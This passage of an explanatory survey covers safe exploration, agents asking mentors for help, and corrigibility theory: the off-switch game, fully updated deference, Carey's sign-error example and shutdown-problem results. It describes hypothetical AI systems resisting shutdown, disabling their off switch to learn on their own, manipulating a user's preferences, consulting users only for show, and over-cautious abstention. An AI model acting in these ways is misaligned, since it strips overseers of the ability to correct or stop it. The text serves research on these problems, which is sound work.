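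Taylor and colleagues propose conservative concepts, which are classifiers that accept typical examples and reject strange ones. For a system that makes screwdrivers, the simplest rule that fits the data is too broad because it accepts tiny ones. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 objects in the training set, so the system could never make a new one. One suggestion between these extremes is to accept only what is unambiguously a screwdriver. This resembles KWIK learning, in which the learner answers only when all its remaining hypotheses agree. If one hypothesis allows any length and another allows only 10 to 40 centimetres, the system would stay within that range.

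The difficulty then lies in choosing the hypotheses. If there are too few, they may all accept the same bad design, but if there are too many, some hypothesis will reject any given new object, and the concept will again cover only the training set. Taylor and colleagues themselves doubt whether "conservative concepts" form a natural category.

The alignment researcher Christiano (2016) objected that a good learner needs no separate device of this kind, using the example of a system that must make a burrito without poison in it. To Christiano, relying on the system to extend the idea of a burrito correctly to new cases seemed hopeless. The objection instead assumes a reliable judge that can evaluate any burrito, with the system rewarded for making burritos that pass. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a competent learner will learn it and stick to it, because straying into doubtful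 cases reduces its reward.

Yudkowsky replied that this seems to require a judge that the system cannot take over and that recognises poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more capable than the system. It could evaluate perhaps 1% of the burritos and use about 50 times as much computation on each as the system used to make it.

Christiano's argument is persuasive for mistakes that are tolerable during learning. A judge who checks one burrito in a hundred will eventually teach the system to avoid a bad ingredient, but somebody may already have eaten a bad burrito that wasn't checked. Where a single error is irreparable, the system must exclude doubtful cases before it receives any feedback about them, which is the purpose of a conservative concept.

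### The price of too much caution

Pessimism stops being useful when it covers every conceivable outcome. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that an agent planning for the worst possible result did more harm than good. The example with world-models A, B and C shows why if we add a fourth, very improbable world-model in which the familiar action also yields 0. If β is high enough to include this model, both actions have a pessimistic value of 0. The agent must then call its mentor, and without one it has no reason to prefer the familiar action to the novel one.

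Bajgar and Horenovsky similarly want the tolerated risk to be extremely low but above zero, since practically every action carries some risk and a system that accepted none would be unable to act. They note that society tolerates about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 road vehicles, although they expect advanced AI systems to achieve much lower rates in some uses.

A single needless abstention usually does little harm, but there can be many of them. Under the earlier stakes of 1 and 99, imagine a system that has a 99.9% chance of being right in 99 cases out of 100 and a 95% chance in the remaining case. On average, acting gains 0.9 in each of the 99 cases and loses 4 in the other. A system that always abstains avoids the loss of 4 but gives up a total gain of about 89. Excess caution can also lead people to weaken a safeguard, as Uber's engineers did when they delayed emergency braking.

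A system that abstains selectively can avoid much of this loss. Plaut reports, for example, that prompts allowing language model agents to quit risky tasks made them safer while reducing their helpfulness only slightly. Some risks are still worth taking, and Plaut would have the agent leave the decision to take them to a supervisor, who may choose to go ahead.

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many systems do this at once. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After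 Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Occasional requests cause little delay when they are spread out over time, but the blackout triggered them across the fleet at once.

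## Asking for help

A robotaxi at a dark traffic light can ask a person whether to cross. The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why such help can be valuable, because no agent can solve it alone. The agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried, with no information about which is which. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0 forever.

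### Why trial and error fails

Two worlds can differ only in which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. An agent picks the first action with the same probability q in both. Over T steps, it loses about (1 − q)T on average in the world where the first action leads to Heaven, and about qT in the other. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a small loss in both worlds. Learning doesn't help, because the agent gets its first evidence only when it can no longer act on it. If the agent could also stay where it is for a reward of 0, it would avoid Hell but earn no more than it would there.

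More time to explore can make matters worse. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since any neglected course of action might turn out to be better. They proved that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent, assuming that the agent cannot secure near-maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. An agent that falls into a trap still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

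Theorists have used three kinds of assumption to get around the problem:

- **Recoverable errors.** Someone resets the agent from time to time, or it can get back to any state from any other. Some theorists achieve the same effect by judging the agent only on what it does from its current position, so that an agent in Hell has a perfect record from then on.
- **Prior knowledge.** The agent knows from the start exactly which actions are forbidden, or it knows one policy that is completely safe.
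- **A mentor.** The agent can ask somebody who knows what to do.

The first assumption is reasonable for a video game but not for a car, because good driving after a crash cannot make up for it. The second requires someone to write down in advance what is dangerous. A mentor can instead supply that knowledge when a situation comes up.

### An agent that consults a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, contains the most general result of this kind. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, an environment in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The environment can have infinitely many states, the agent cannot undo some moves, and nobody resets it. At any step the agent can query the mentor, who shows which action she would take in that state.

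The agent's regret compares two separate runs of T steps from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent:

Regret = E[Σ r(mentor's state, mentor's action) − Σ r(agent's state, agent's action)].

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is close to T, the largest possible value. The second measure is the expected number of queries. An agent can avoid all regret by asking at every step or make no queries by never asking, so the aim is for both regret and queries to grow more slowly than T. The agent then performs nearly as well as its mentor on average while asking for help less and less often.

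To save queries, the agent must be able to reuse old answers. The paper therefore assumes local generalization, which means that the mentor's advice for one state remains nearly as good in similar states. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′).

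Suppose L is 0.02 per centimetre and the owner once showed the coffee robot how to reach round a vase 10 cm from the mug. If the next vase is 11 cm from the mug, repeating that movement adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk of breaking it, compared with what the owner would do now.

The agent follows these steps:

1. A standard learning algorithm, which learns from the mentor's answers, proposes an action.
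2. Among the unfamiliar states it has asked about before, the agent finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If this state is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor and stores her answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. On a small, randomly chosen share of steps it also asks, so that the learning algorithm keeps receiving feedback in familiar states.

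The agent therefore acts on its own only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar state. Even at a familiar worktop, the robot asks for help if the learning algorithm proposes pushing the vase aside and the owner has only ever reached round it. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has no stored answers at the first step, so it asks and follows the mentor to Heaven.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

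The proof has three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one learning problem into a guarantee for a harder one. The figures below assume a million steps, states described by a single number, and L = 1. They omit constants and logarithms.

The first reduction starts from a learner that sees the mentor's action after every prediction. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple set of policies, this learner makes very few mistakes. A learner that asks the mentor on only k of the T steps, chosen at random, makes at most about T/k times as many. With roughly 32,000 queries in a million steps, it makes about 32 mistakes.

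The second adds the familiarity check. Because the agent acts alone only near a state where the mentor took the same action, each mistake adds a risk of at most L times ε. With ε set to 0.001, the 32 mistakes add a total risk of about 3%. The check also requires more queries, about 1,000 in one dimension, because the agent needs stored answers spaced closely enough to cover the states it meets.

The third moves from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, with the same algorithm. The agent can fall behind the mentor by choosing worse actions or by ending up in worse states. If the total added risk is small, the agent will probably encounter mostly the same states as the mentor. If it leaves the mentor's path, it can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step for the rest of the run. The regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the total added risk, or about 32,000.

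In general, for states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of queries grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms. The exponent is always below 1, so both averages per step tend to zero. According to the paper, this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and gradually stop needing help in an unfamiliar world of unlimited size, where mistakes can be permanent and nobody resets it.

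The rate, however, is very slow unless the states are simple:

| Numbers describing a state | Regret after a million steps | Share of the maximum | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The limits on queries follow the same pattern, so an agent that needs ten numbers to describe each state might ask for help on half of its first million steps. A single camera image contains many thousands of numbers. These are upper limits for the worst case, and an agent in a more orderly world could do much better. Progress is slow because covering a space with many dimensions takes many questions, and the paper suggests that examples collected beforehand would speed it up. Irreversible errors apparently don't cause the slowness, since a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko for infinitely many states has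 the same exponent even though it assumes that every error is recoverable.

### Why both assumptions are necessary

Local generalization is not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that with such policies, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They divided a line of possible states into many short sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent cannot use the mentor's answer in one section to infer the safe action in the next.

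Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. On about 90% of the steps, the agent is in a section it has never asked about and has to guess, and half of these guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore less than 1 in 50,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

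This is why the later theorem requires a set of policies of limited complexity, as measured by VC or Littlestone dimension. Limited complexity is not enough on its own. Without local generalization, a wrong action can be fatal even in a state very close to a familiar one, so the agent must make no mistakes at all, which is not possible even with a simple set of policies.

### Earlier guarantees for smaller worlds

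Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also has a mentor, but its reward guarantee measures the agent's performance from its current position, as in the first kind of assumption above. Two papers from 2019 do evaluate the agent on the states it gets into. Both require a finite number of states, so with enough time the agent could ask about every one, but a robot in a kitchen will probably never encounter exactly the same state twice.

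In Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. It regularly samples one from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It lets the mentor take a step instead if any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the planned action. The mentor must avoid every trap and have at least a small chance of picking the best long-term action. Given such a mentor, the agent approaches the performance of the best possible policy, even if the mentor often chooses poorly among the safe actions, whereas the newer theorem guarantees only that the agent matches the mentor.

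Maillard and colleagues (2019) use a different kind of help in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*. Their agent specifies a policy and receives sample runs of what would happen if it followed that policy. Providing these runs is a lot to ask of a helper. An owner who can show a robot how to reach round a vase may not be able to predict the results of every plan the robot might propose.

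The next table gives the growth rates for a million steps, again without constants. For Kosoy, who gives later rewards less weight, it uses the equivalent planning horizon.

| Source | Form of help | Regret | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, one dimension | The mentor's action | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Kosoy | The mentor's action | 32,000 | 32 |
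| Maillard and colleagues | Steps of sample runs | 1,000 | 14 |

The constants make the two older results less impressive than they look here. Kosoy's regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by at least 1,000. The bound would then exceed a million, the most an agent could lose. The bounds of Maillard and colleagues depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that these bounds grow in proportion to T in the worst case.

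### Imperfect detectors and imperfect mentors

The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* needs exact distances between states, which amounts to having a perfect novelty detector. Real detectors can wrongly group a dog with cats. If a detector's estimate is a tenth of the true distance, each mistake can be ten times as risky as the proof allows. If the detector misses the relevant feature entirely, as the detectors in CoinRun tended to miss the moved coin, the proof gives no useful limit on the damage.

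The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because an agent that matches a careless mentor will be about as careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell respond that in high-stakes uses, people should provide a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

People who know the right answer may still fail to pass it on. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which a human operator held facts that were missing from the agent's request and records. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, when the agent had proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with only 7% of replies from an uncalibrated simulated user. Experiments with simulated mentors may therefore greatly overstate the value of asking. The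 theorem avoids this problem because its mentor demonstrates an action and does not have to work out which fact the agent lacks.

A robot is more likely to get the help it needs if it words its request well. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes an earlier method by Tellex and colleagues that chooses the words most likely to lead a listener to the right action. With this method, a coffee robot facing two vases would ask its owner to move the blue vase instead of just asking for help. The method did not account for how much a particular listener knows about the scene or the robot.

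### Waiting for an answer

In the theorem, the mentor answers within the same step, but a person may be busy, asleep or looking after other machines. Suppose 50 robots each ask for help about once an hour at random times, and one supervisor needs a minute on average to answer, so she is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. In a standard queueing model, a request waits about five minutes before she starts on it, compared with one minute for 30 robots. Plaut concedes that asking becomes impractical at some ratio of agents to supervisors. Plaut thinks developers should not deploy agents in high-stakes areas without at least partial supervision, though commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway.

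An agent that asks for help early can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) has language model agents choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that can deliver by a deadline, without telling them the deadline. An agent can search for the deadline, ask the person, or work on the parts of the task that do not depend on it, such as calculating each supplier's full cost. In some settings, the person is available only a quarter of the time. If the two parts that do not depend on the deadline take one period each, an agent that asks at the start has a 44% chance of receiving an answer by the time it has finished both. An agent that asks only when it gets stuck waits four periods on average.

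Asking for help works when an agent is choosing a supplier because nothing bad happens while it waits. Uber's software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash, too late to ask anyone for help. An agent that asks for help therefore still needs a fallback policy that is safe until the answer arrives, and such a policy is hard to find on a motorway, even with a mentor.

### Robots that ask

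Robots can learn when asking for help is worthwhile. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions while also checking the robot's object detections. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third it used a policy trained on 134 simulated missions to estimate the long-term value of asking. The training included predicting how far the robot would get alone and how much a person would help.

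| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground under the learned policy than under the fixed rules, with about a third fewer interruptions. Participants found alerts most useful as reminders when they were busy checking objects. On average, the robot resumed effective exploration about 11 seconds after an alert, a delay that hardly matters when it is stuck in front of an obstacle. But the training rewarded progress in exploration, so the robot learned to ask for help when it was stuck. Recognising that it is stuck is easier than recognising that its next movement could do irreparable harm.

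Some robots respond to uncertainty by asking questions. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) reports 70 trials in which a Fetch robot had to find objects in scattered or cluttered scenes from ambiguous instructions. The robot could remove obstacles or ask questions. Policies with an explicit estimate of uncertainty did better than GPT-5.1, which tended to commit to the wrong object. The comparison also included a version of GPT-5.1 that used the same perception software but not the uncertainty estimates. The paper attributes the failures to committing to an object too early rather than to poor vision.

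A question is useful only if the answer addresses the cause of the uncertainty. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) therefore asks the user to clarify an unclear instruction, but requests retraining when the robot's control policy cannot perform the task. It uses conformal prediction, which keeps enough candidate answers to include a right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *INSIGHT* (2025) found this method useful mainly as a baseline for deciding when a robot should ask for help. Models that tracked how the robot's uncertainty changed over a sequence of actions were more promising, and worked most reliably when people had labelled the training data in detail.

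### Software agents that ask

Language model agents often fail to ask when an answer would help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, contains programming and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent discovers only as it works. The main score combines precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 20 questions to cover four of five gaps has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8, and scores only 0.32. All frontier models tested by April 2026 recovered at most a fraction of the performance they achieved with full information. Some held wrong beliefs without noticing any gap, while others recognised their uncertainty but still made the error.

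Newer models also ask fairly few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On information-finding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in fewer than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

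Asking did not reliably improve the results. Across repeated runs of the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse. On information tasks, agents that asked about a missing requirement went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%). They met the same requirements 61% of the time when they worked from the original, complete request. Part of the problem was that 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

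Training can improve how models ask for help. In the HiL-Bench study, rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for asking precise and complete questions improved its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks. An agent trained with a partner who always supplies the missing fact may still learn to stop asking after one reply. The operators in *From Questions to Decisions* often left out the fact needed to correct the agent, so an agent working with them would frequently need to ask again.

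## Uncertainty about what people want

The coffee robot may not know whether reaching across the worktop will topple the vase, which is a question of fact, or whether its owner would mind, which is a question about its objective. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use "empirical uncertainty" to mean ignorance of how the world works. A designer has "specification uncertainty" when she could describe her preferences exactly, given enough time, but does not yet know what that description would be.

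Uncertainty about the objective can give a system its own reason to accept correction. A robot that only tries to make as many cups of coffee as possible makes fewer if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that instead tries to do what its owner wants, and allows that it may be wrong about what that is, can treat her attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is making a mistake. Plaut uses the same reasoning to respond to the worry that systems will hide their doubts.

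In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong describes an agent that holds a probability distribution over different values and updates it as information comes in. He cites a 2011 proposal by Dewey for machines that learn moral facts. In 2016, Russell and colleagues formalised uncertainty about values as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to infer this from her behaviour.

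### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) studies shutdown using the simplest possible assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

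An informed person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs about U therefore gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice on its own. Deferring beats acting by the average loss that the person prevents, and it beats switching off by the average gain that she allows. Both differences are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

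Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person blocks the action when it is worth −10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

This advantage exists only because her decision depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

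People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which falls to 2, the value of acting, at e = 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, deferring is better exactly when e is less than 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, it defers only to somebody who errs less often than it expects to err itself.

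| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The person allows an action worth U to her with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she errs 12% of the time when the stakes (the size of U) are 10 and less than 0.01% of the time when they are 50. This model is reasonable for choosing lunch, but less so for judging a plan whose dangers she cannot see.

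Sometimes the robot should not defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has a clear task and an unreliable passenger, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Making a robot as unsure as possible for the sake of safety also makes it less useful. In the paper's calculations for a robot sold to many customers, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but lowered that value, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

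### Treating a stated reward as evidence

If an agent maximizes the average reward and can't ask anyone or learn more about what the reward is, it behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. Its uncertainty then makes no difference to what it does. An agent that works alone therefore needs another way to take uncertainty into account, such as planning for the worst case.

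Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, combine worst-case planning with a new way of reading instructions. Their example is an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward says nothing sensible about it. The robot treats the reward she wrote as evidence about what she meant, given where she expected to use it:

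1. For each candidate true reward, it works out how well the behaviour produced by the written reward would score in the training environment.
2. The higher this score, the likelier it is that an engineer with that true reward would have written what she wrote.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior over true rewards.
4. It draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and picks the route that does best under the worst of them.

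In symbols, the second step assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true score in training),

where β now measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards.

The training maps contain no lava, so the written reward gives no evidence about lava's value. Suppose crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that plans for the average would drive straight through, while one that plans for the worst case would go round, provided the detour reduces its reward by less than 10.

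Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers describing each square. When the engineer's reward was a simple function of those numbers, the robot mostly avoided the lava. When it instead used the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, all the methods did worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The approach also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to differ, because the robot headed for a target where the readings still matched.

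Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest following up with questions to the designer. Worst-case planning also needs a sensible zero point, such as the typical result in training, because otherwise an arbitrary choice of units can determine which action looks safe. Finally, the candidates must include something close to the true reward. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, the method assumes only that the agent has a prior over true rewards and can approximate the posterior. But the most serious objections to the whole approach are about that prior.

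### When the agent has nothing left to learn

MIRI's main objection is the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers in order to learn has no reason to keep deferring once it has learned all it can, and it may predict this. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell on the problem. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent refuses to be switched off, keeps gathering evidence about what people want, and then acts on its final estimate.

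The off-switch paper states that its result depends on the person's decision being the only source of information. In the example above, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. If the robot could disable its switch and then learn U for itself without any loss, it would get 6.

This does little harm if the robot really does discover what people want, but it is dangerous if the robot's final estimate is wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent with three hypotheses: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Shouting at it to stop can change how it divides its belief among the three, but cannot teach it that people want none of them. The coffee robot has the same problem if it never considered that its owner might care only about the inherited china. Once it is certain that she does not mind (p = 1), it will attribute any protest to human error.

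Russell replied that such certainty could arise only from a prior that gives the truth zero probability, and that designers should avoid such priors. If the prior leaves out the exact truth but includes something very close, so that people get 99.9% of the value they could have had, they will probably still be much better off than without the robot. If the robot plans only to keep observing, it will ask about that too, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

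Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the possibilities it has not ruled out. He thinks this average would be disastrously far from human values for any learning rule people currently know how to state. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

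The objection seems right about what uncertainty can guarantee. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the agent's model is wrong, and the theorem doesn't apply in those cases. Russell can still claim progress, because a rule for learning preferences may be far easier to write than the preferences themselves. He compares this to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. The 99.9% reply is weaker where errors are irreparable, since a robot that makes perfect coffee every day for years but breaks one heirloom might well pass that test.

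### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming mistake can remove a robot's incentive to obey. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the person that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

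A faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says. It is unsure about θ, but no value of θ would make it stop. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, people lose 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions people give. Adding a shutdown button that the robot may ignore does not change this result.

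If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, people can average 0.9, but a faulty robot may then find a route on which nobody can press the button. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. Making the robot indifferent to the button also fails if the robot gains even slightly by avoiding it. Thornley proves more generally in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even when they lose something by doing so.

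One response is to test the robot's model before relying on it. Carey describes a proposal by Milli and others in which the robot obeys every order for a while, then checks how well its model would have predicted those orders. This catches some errors in the model, but Carey points out that people still can't correct the robot when the model has other errors. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small, verified piece of code instead of an entire prior.

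Two papers also look for guarantees that don't depend on getting human preferences right first. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result needs an agent that is already trying to satisfy a human's preferences, and building one is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utilities, including a penalty based on whether the switch still works, is enough for correctable behaviour in a version of the off-switch game. In both, an agent may accept correction even when it is certain of its objective.

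### People who mislead, or know less

Even with a correct prior, an assistant can have only a weak reason to defer to its user. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant should book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, which might happen because she is lying, deceiving herself or speaking over a bad line.

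The assistant may be right to ignore her if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and Neth argues that a prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to get right.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If her answer has a 2% chance of being misleading and the assistant can still choose after hearing it, the assistant loses nothing by asking, but it will book regardless of her answer. Its logs would show that it consulted her every time.

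The theorem also assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or avoid unknown odds, sometimes turn down free information because it might mislead them. Designers therefore can't assume that the pessimistic agents discussed earlier will also consult people.

A person's preferences can also change. In the +10 or −10 example, a robot that could persuade her to like the action in every case would raise its expected payoff from 6 to 10. Neth warns that letting people switch the robot off would not solve this, because someone whose preferences have changed may no longer want to.

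In the original game, the person has all the relevant knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code that would delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

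| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an average of 1 across the two versions. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant with the right objective sometimes acts without asking the user, even when she is perfectly rational.

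If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under several conditions, including that it knows what the person has observed.

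A robot may also read people too literally to be corrected. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, have a person and a robot build a shape from blocks, with two blocks left to place. Shape A needs both at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the person wants A and places her block at the side, an ordinary goal-inferring robot reasons that a builder of A would always do this, while a builder of B would do it half the time. If b is its prior belief in A, its new belief is

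2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If she places hers on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes B. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds belief in B, she cannot stop it from completing B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative robot assumes that the person chose her move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would have placed her block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A, whatever its prior. They prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal in games where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Critics have objected that such a robot may be more sensitive to whether people signal this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it is in any case more responsive to what people do.

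### Do language models acquire this kind of uncertainty?

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) connect the theory to current training. They prove that if people are rational only within limits, a machine will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about their utility. Representing this uncertainty does not guarantee that the machine will defer to them.

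Common training methods may not account for uncertainty about what people want. A language model writes pairs of answers, people pick the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, with no measure of uncertainty. Even if it gave a range of scores, training for the highest average score would ignore the range. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning to avoid the same problem.

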